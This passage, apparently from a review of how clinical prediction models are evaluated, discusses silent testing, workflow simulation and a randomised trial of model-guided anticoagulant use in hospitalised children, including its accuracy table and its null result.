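A model can also affect how hospitals record the outcome. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order antibiotics and a culture. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert might prompt these orders and so turn a false positive into a recorded case of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after their four health systems adopted the new model, which makes a large effect less likely.

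### Silent testing and simulation

A hospital can avoid these feedback effects by first running a model silently, scoring new patients without showing anyone the results. This gives an operating point for the model and one for current practice in the same patients. Silent testing is harder once a hospital depends on alerts. Wong and colleagues could run the old sepsis model silently after the new one took over, but they could not run both silently because the hospitals needed one for patient care.

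Silent testing cannot show how staff would respond to alerts or whether responding would help. Simulating the workflow can partly show how staff would respond, and it can begin before anyone builds a model. *Many happy returns* (2024), a study of platelet supplies in hospital blood banks, simulated hypothetical models of varying accuracy to see whether even a perfect one would help much. If it would not, there is no reason to develop a real one. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol, plans a similar check on specialist availability and clinic capacity before committing resources to implementation.

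The results depend on what the researchers assume about treatment. Mišić and colleagues assumed that the clinician would prevent 10% of readmissions, although the programme did not yet exist. Simulators built from records of past care still need such assumptions. The one described in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) can estimate how bed capacity affects waiting times, but not how delayed care affects survival.

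### A randomised trial of using a model

A randomised trial can test whether patients do better when doctors use a model. Walker, French and colleagues (2023) report one in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*. Their model estimates a young patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. They randomly assigned admissions at a children's hospital in Nashville to usual care or model-guided care and analysed 17,427 of them. The model scored patients in both groups every day. In the model-guided group, a haematologist reviewed patients whose predicted risk was 2.5% or more and advised their doctors on whether to start a preventive anticoagulant.

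The researchers measured the model's accuracy only in the usual-care group, where its predictions could not affect treatment:

| | Clot | No clot | Total | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 882 | 932 | 5.4% |
| Not flagged | 8 | 7,770 | 7,778 | 0.1% |
| Total | 58 | 8,652 | 8,710 | 0.7% |

The useful interval runs from 0.1% to 5.4%. If the decision threshold equals the 2.5% cut-off, the model's relative utility is 0.47, so it achieves almost half the gain of perfect prediction.

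Yet model-guided care did not reduce clots. They occurred in 77 of 8,717 admissions (0.9%) under model-guided care and 58 of 8,710 (0.7%) under usual care, a difference of 2.2 more per 1,000 admissions (95% confidence interval, 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more).

Most flagged patients never received the treatment. The haematologists did not work on weekends or holidays, so they reviewed only 490 of the 974 flagged patients in the model-guided group. They judged 203 of these unsuitable for an anticoagulant, for reasons such as a high risk of bleeding, and recommended it for the other 287. The patients' own doctors started it in only 74 cases, often because they expected to discharge the patient or remove a central line soon. Flagged patients under usual care had a clot rate of 5.4%, so about four clots would be expected among 74 patients. Preventing all four would have had little effect on the total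 number of clots, and the trial was designed to detect a fall of about 40%.

The trial therefore shows that using the model this way did not help, but it leaves open whether the drug would have prevented clots if more patients had received it. Seven of the 74 treated patients developed a clot, a higher rate than in the usual-care group, but after adjustment for predicted risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

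Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients with those of caregivers without it. This keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group. It also reduces the risk, present in before-and-after comparisons, of mistaking other changes in care for an effect of the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have published the protocol for such a trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. In its stepped-wedge design, clusters switch from usual care to the prediction system at different times and in random order.
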